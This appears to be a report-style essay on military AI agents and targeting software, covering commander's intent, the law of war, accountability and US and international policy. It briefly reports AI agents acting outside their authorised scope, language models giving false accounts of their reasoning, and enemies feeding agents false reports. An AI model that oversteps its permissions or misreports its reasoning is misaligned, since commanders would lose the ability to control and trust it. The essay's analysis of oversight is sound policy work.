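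These are two forecasts, and the one about staff officers is much easier to believe. Agents can already draft plans and sort reports, though unevenly, and four years is a long time at the current rate of progress. A central program that directs weapons would need far more authority, which better software does not provide. Petraeus says the United States has yet to make some of the necessary institutional changes.

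Even a staff officer has some power to command, though, because staffs issue some orders in the commander's name. An AI staff officer with permission to move fuel lorries would be directing human drivers, possibly while the commander slept. An army should decide whether it wants that before it gives the agent access to the system that sends orders. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) favours staffs with agents, but it also recommends testing such staffs against attacks and, above all, having officers learn how agents work and how to build them.

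### Whether commander's intent can bind an agent

Proposals for commanding AI agents rely on the commander's intent to control them when nobody is watching. An agent can read a statement of that intent and plan from it, but it is unclear whether the statement would also stop the agent from doing things the commander would never have allowed and had not thought to forbid.

*Synthesized Command & Control* proposes building the commander's intent, operational limits and means of oversight into the software, so that they apply continuously and do not depend on a person stepping in now and then. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) develops the idea by separating what should change slowly, such as the intent and policy limits, from what has to change quickly as the battle develops. At the river, the need for a crossing that can carry tanks would stay fixed while the agent changed routes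 every few minutes. This addresses the real danger that an agent gradually drifts from its purpose during a long task. But it is a design idea, and neither publication reports a trial showing that it works.

A separate program can enforce some limits on an agent even if the agent completely misunderstands its orders. For example, if the brigade lets an agent assign boats for the crossing, the engineers can deny it access to the artillery network, cap the number of boats it may move and make its authority expire at dawn.

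The purpose itself is harder to enforce. The agent may find that a neighbouring brigade has 20 idle boats and order them to the river, which fits the intent, but the brigade needs them at noon. Experienced officers already know to call first, so nobody wrote that rule down.

Forbidding everything that the order does not mention would prevent this, but it would also defeat much of the purpose of intent. The Army wants a company commander who finds an unexpected ford to use it. An agent has to use the ford and leave the boats, although the order mentions neither. People get this wrong too, but they share years of training and a fairly good sense of what would anger their commander.

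Written instructions may not be enough. In 2026 some developers' agents acted outside their authorised scope despite restrictions. Not every agent will necessarily do this, but a brigade should remove an agent's access where it can, rather than rely on a sentence in a prompt.

The US government has noticed the problem in general terms. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons, so that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Nichols objects that "respect" implies being able to choose whether to follow a rule, which no ordinary tool can do. A buyer probably only needs to ask for behaviour that testers can check: the agent takes orders only from authorised people, stops when one of them tells it to, and asks when two orders conflict.

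An enemy can exploit even an agent that passes those tests. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would prevent adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or harm civilians. At the river, a false report from the enemy that the bridge had collapsed could lead the agent to send every boat to the wrong bank, even though its orders were unchanged and it was still following the commander's intent.

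A test of intent should therefore include false reports as well as fords and other people's boats. Testers would count how often the agent missed a chance the commander would have wanted it to take, and how often it did something the commander would have forbidden. Human officers should face the same cases to provide a baseline for judging the agent's scores.

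## Legal duties and responsibility

The law of war places duties on people and states, so an officer who acts on a program's advice has the same duties as one who acts on a sergeant's. Its main treaty on attacks is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its basic rules are also customary law, which binds every state. The Pentagon's AI contracts must now allow any lawful use, so the law is the main limit left in them.

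### The law of attack

The rule of distinction allows an attacker to target only fighters and military objectives. If the attacker is in doubt about a building that civilians normally use, such as a school, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. They must also call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian.

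Courts judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, not by what investigators learned later. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces had besieged Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

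An honest mistake doesn't breach this test, but a commander gains no protection by failing to look. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A ten-minute drone check may be feasible before a strike on a warehouse but not while enemy guns are shelling a crossing.

### What the Red Cross says about software

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, gave its view of these systems in comments on a report it had commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* holds that people must make the legal determinations themselves, including whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. They may use software to inform those decisions, and the law gives them some reason to, since it requires them to assess information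 from all available sources. But relying on a single software output to decide that an object is a lawful target is "unlikely to satisfy this obligation".

Holland Michel's report explains that this is difficult in practice because, when one system merges steps that used to involve different people, the user may be left to decide only whether to trust it. The ICRC therefore wants users to have the time and ability to challenge an output and check it against another source. It notes that armies already recognise "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. The ICRC is most cautious about tools that recommend actions or make predictions.

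The ICRC does not propose banning decision-support software. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that refusing it can also be wrong. If a well-constrained program would spare civilians, a commander who chooses a familiar but less discriminating human process accepts avoidable deaths to feel innocent. This is a fair point, but it depends on evidence that the program spares civilians, and nobody has published that evidence for Maven.

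### One strike on an old record

Suppose software recommends a strike on a warehouse that its database lists as an ammunition store. The officer on duty approves the strike within a minute, and the missiles kill 30 people. The enemy had moved the ammunition out two years earlier and displaced families had lived there since the spring, but nobody had updated the record.

Whether the officer broke the law depends on what the screen showed and what else the officer could have done. If the screen showed the date of the last observation and a drone was available, a reasonable commander would have checked the target first. If the screen did not show the date, and trainers had told staff that the software detected outdated records, the officer's trust in it is easier to defend. Before the strike on the school at Minab, some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to detect such records.

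The proportionality rule gives little protection here because an officer who wrongly believes that the warehouse holds only shells expects no civilian deaths, so almost any military advantage seems enough to justify an attack. But an estimate of zero may mean only that nobody has checked whether people live there. If one in ten records of that age were wrong, and each wrong record meant 30 deaths, the expected number of deaths per attack would be three. The law sets no such formula, but a careful officer would at least ask how old the estimate was.

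Even a careless approval is rarely a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, generally requires intent and knowledge. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Its crew had mistaken the hospital for a building they believed the Taliban held. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because it found that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

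**The superior who set the pace** may be more at fault than the officer. Suppose a general orders 1,000 strikes in a day and provides three reviewers, each working one eight-hour shift. At ten minutes per target, they can check 144, so the other 856 strikes will go ahead with little or no checking. The general could have foreseen this, and because the duty of precaution also applies to those who plan attacks, the general may have breached it directly.

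Convicting the general would be harder. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. If the officer made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for which the general could be held liable.

Something similar happened without AI after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought it wrong to hold the aircrew responsible, because others had given them the target. The committee also considered it inappropriate to blame senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information.

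**The state** is the easiest to hold responsible. It is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it owes compensation for violations even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the embassy building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. But China is a powerful government, while the families from the warehouse would probably find it very hard to sue a foreign state, and any payment might come without an admission of fault.

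**The vendor** is the least exposed to legal liability. The International Criminal Court tries people, not companies, and an engineer who did not know about the strike could hardly have intended it. American civil law also protects military suppliers. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in 1992 because American law bars such suits over combat.

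A vendor that concealed a known fault might still face a claim from the government. But Palantir has said it is not responsible for the underlying data, and in this case the data were the problem. The White House memorandum of June 2026 also calls for contracts to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or materially modify it without the government's approval. That gives the government more control over the software and less excuse to blame the supplier.

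### The responsibility gap

In a well-known 2007 argument, the philosopher Robert Sparrow claimed that using autonomous weapons is wrong because a just war requires that somebody can fairly answer for each death. He argued that no one meets this requirement when such a weapon kills, since the programmer cannot foresee everything that a learning machine will do, the commander does not control its choice of target, and punishing the machine would be pointless.

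The argument is weaker for software that only advises, because a person approves every strike. But the person who approved the warehouse strike may have had no practical way to discover the error. The analyst who let the record go out of date, the designer who left its date off the screen and the general who demanded 1,000 strikes all contributed to the mistaken strike, but perhaps none of them did enough wrong for a court to convict. The ICRC insists that responsibility stays with people, but accepts that these systems may make it harder to enforce individual criminal responsibility.

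Filler replies that any gap comes from how institutions choose to behave, not from the technology. Human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and a soldier's memory is a poor record of them. Software can log the information it had, the options it rejected and what the user did. In the warehouse case, a log might show that the officer opened the recommendation at 14:02, approved it at 14:03 and never opened the source report.

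A log can also be evidence against superiors. If it shows that the median approval time in a headquarters was 40 seconds over a week, and that the general saw this figure every morning, the general can hardly claim not to have known how little checking was done. Such evidence matters because, as Filler warns, institutions tend to blame the operator while leaders plead that they lacked knowledge or control. He uses the term "moral car wash" for the use of technology to make violence feel authorised instead of personally owned.

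He also distinguishes traceability, a property of the records, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for what the records show. An armed force owns its logs and may decline to release them. The Pentagon had still not published its findings on the Minab strike almost nine months later. IAPS wants AI systems to keep human-readable traces of their reasoning. Language models can produce false accounts of their reasoning, so a record of what the officer opened, and when, would be more reliable evidence.

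Audit trails are of little use unless someone reads them, and monitoring is patchy even where official guidance encourages it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps to teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

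In Filler's best example, a US Navy captain who is asleep when her ship negligently collides with another can still lose her command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. Losing a command is not a criminal punishment, though, and needs much less proof. His reply therefore shows how armed forces could close much of the gap through dismissal, discipline and compensation, but not that a court could convict anyone for the warehouse.

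### Whether advisory software needs a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine, before using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the treaty but has its own policy of reviewing weapons.

The Protocol does not specify whether a program that only recommends targets requires review. The argument against review is that such software, like a map or spreadsheet, harms nobody until a person acts on it, and that legally reviewing every such tool would be impractical. IAPS disagrees and calls for mandatory reviews of AI-DSS as a "means or method of warfare". Even though it fires no weapons, a system that determines which buildings an officer considers, and in what order, changes how a force attacks.

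The second argument is stronger for software like Maven, and a state could limit the burden by basing the need for review on how the output is used. It could review tools that nominate targets, estimate civilian harm or pair targets with weapons, but not one that schedules fuel lorries. For the warehouse, reviewers would ask whether the screen shows a record's age, how often old records prove wrong, and whether an officer working at the planned tempo could check them. They would have to repeat the review after any update that changed the software's answers, which would be difficult for a department that wants new models within 30 days of release.

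How officials classify a system can decide how much scrutiny it gets. Hegseth's September memorandum on counter-drone equipment, which ExecutiveGov summarises, calls for legal reviews of weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. The memorandum does not apply to planning or targeting software in general, but if officials took the same approach to that software, a program that produces the whole target list would be exempt from extensive review.

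### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last reissued in January 2023. It applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. Both must be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires that the weapons be tested realistically against an enemy who adapts, and that trained operators can readily understand the controls.

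Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Supervised weapons that target only equipment, not people, are also exempt when they defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks.

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and IAPS objects that this leaves out software that shapes lethal decisions. It believes the exclusion rests on a mistaken belief that such software preserves human judgement merely because a person acts last. It wants a named individual to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. It also wants operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, which would take far more people than the faster targeting cells have.

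The text is less clear than the critics suggest. A semi-autonomous weapon may use autonomy to identify possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank them, and Maven does similar work. One could argue that Maven, the artillery computer and the howitzer together form a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the software kill chain (the linked steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right.

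Winning that argument would have only a limited effect under the present rules. As part of a semi-autonomous weapon, Maven would have to meet the requirements for testing and clear controls, but it would not need the senior review. The directive is also mainly designed to prevent "unintended engagements", in which force hits people or objects that nobody meant to target. The missiles that destroyed the warehouse hit the building the officer had chosen, so the strike would pass a test that counted only stray missiles.

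### The 2026 revision

The June memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September, and by late November there was no public sign of a new version. The memorandum requires a review every year. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained "a lot more continuity" than change. But he said this before anyone could read the revised directive, on which the safeguards largely depend. Gallego was more worried, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

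In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's report, a new chapter on the future describes a shift from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says that completely autonomous systems may become necessary. It also says that relying on AI alone raises serious legal and moral dilemmas and needs clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

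Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining what to hit. He said people would first need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026).

Congress may write some limits into law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would extend the directive's phrase from weapons to planning. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text does not explain what that judgement involves. An officer who looked at the warehouse for one minute could claim to have exercised it. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when that report was published.

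### International commitments

States have made several political commitments on military AI, none of them legally binding. Their wording is broad enough that it can cover decision-support software. The best known come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Commitment | Main content | Notable states outside it |
|---|---|---|
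| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Develop and use military AI responsibly | Israel; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command | China, Russia |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Keep people responsible and accountable; 61 states endorsed it | China |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2024 | International law applies throughout the life of a military AI system | Russia and North Korea voted against |
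| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | Human responsibility, clear chains of command and testing; 35 of 85 states present signed | United States, China |

Support from the largest military powers has weakened. China endorsed the first REAIM text but not the next two, and the United States endorsed the first two but not the third. Nobody inspects the software, so a state can endorse a text and ignore the practices in it. States that have not endorsed a text can still follow the same practices.

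The talks that might produce binding rules cover a narrower subject, autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some of these weapons and regulate others.

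The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement. Government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC, which wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with limits on the rest, regretted the missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had supported a call in a UN committee for negotiations. A Ukrainian news report, LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), says that Russia obstructed stricter terms and that the United States did not support binding rules. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons could leave out decision-support software, such as the software that recommended the warehouse.

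### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no comparable public pledge. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, with the United States and Russia voting against it.

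The difference in wording matters for software that gives advice. A president who decides alone within six minutes, acting on a program's report of incoming missiles, satisfies the pledge Biden and Xi made. The earlier pledge also covers the steps that inform the decision, so it would at least require people to control the warning.

American policy has also become less settled. A framework that accompanied Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred agencies from using AI to remove people from those critical steps. The June 2026 memorandum rescinds Biden's memorandum and "associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. A law from December 2024 still states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The Senate's bill would go further and bar the military from letting AI decide whether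 to use a nuclear weapon.
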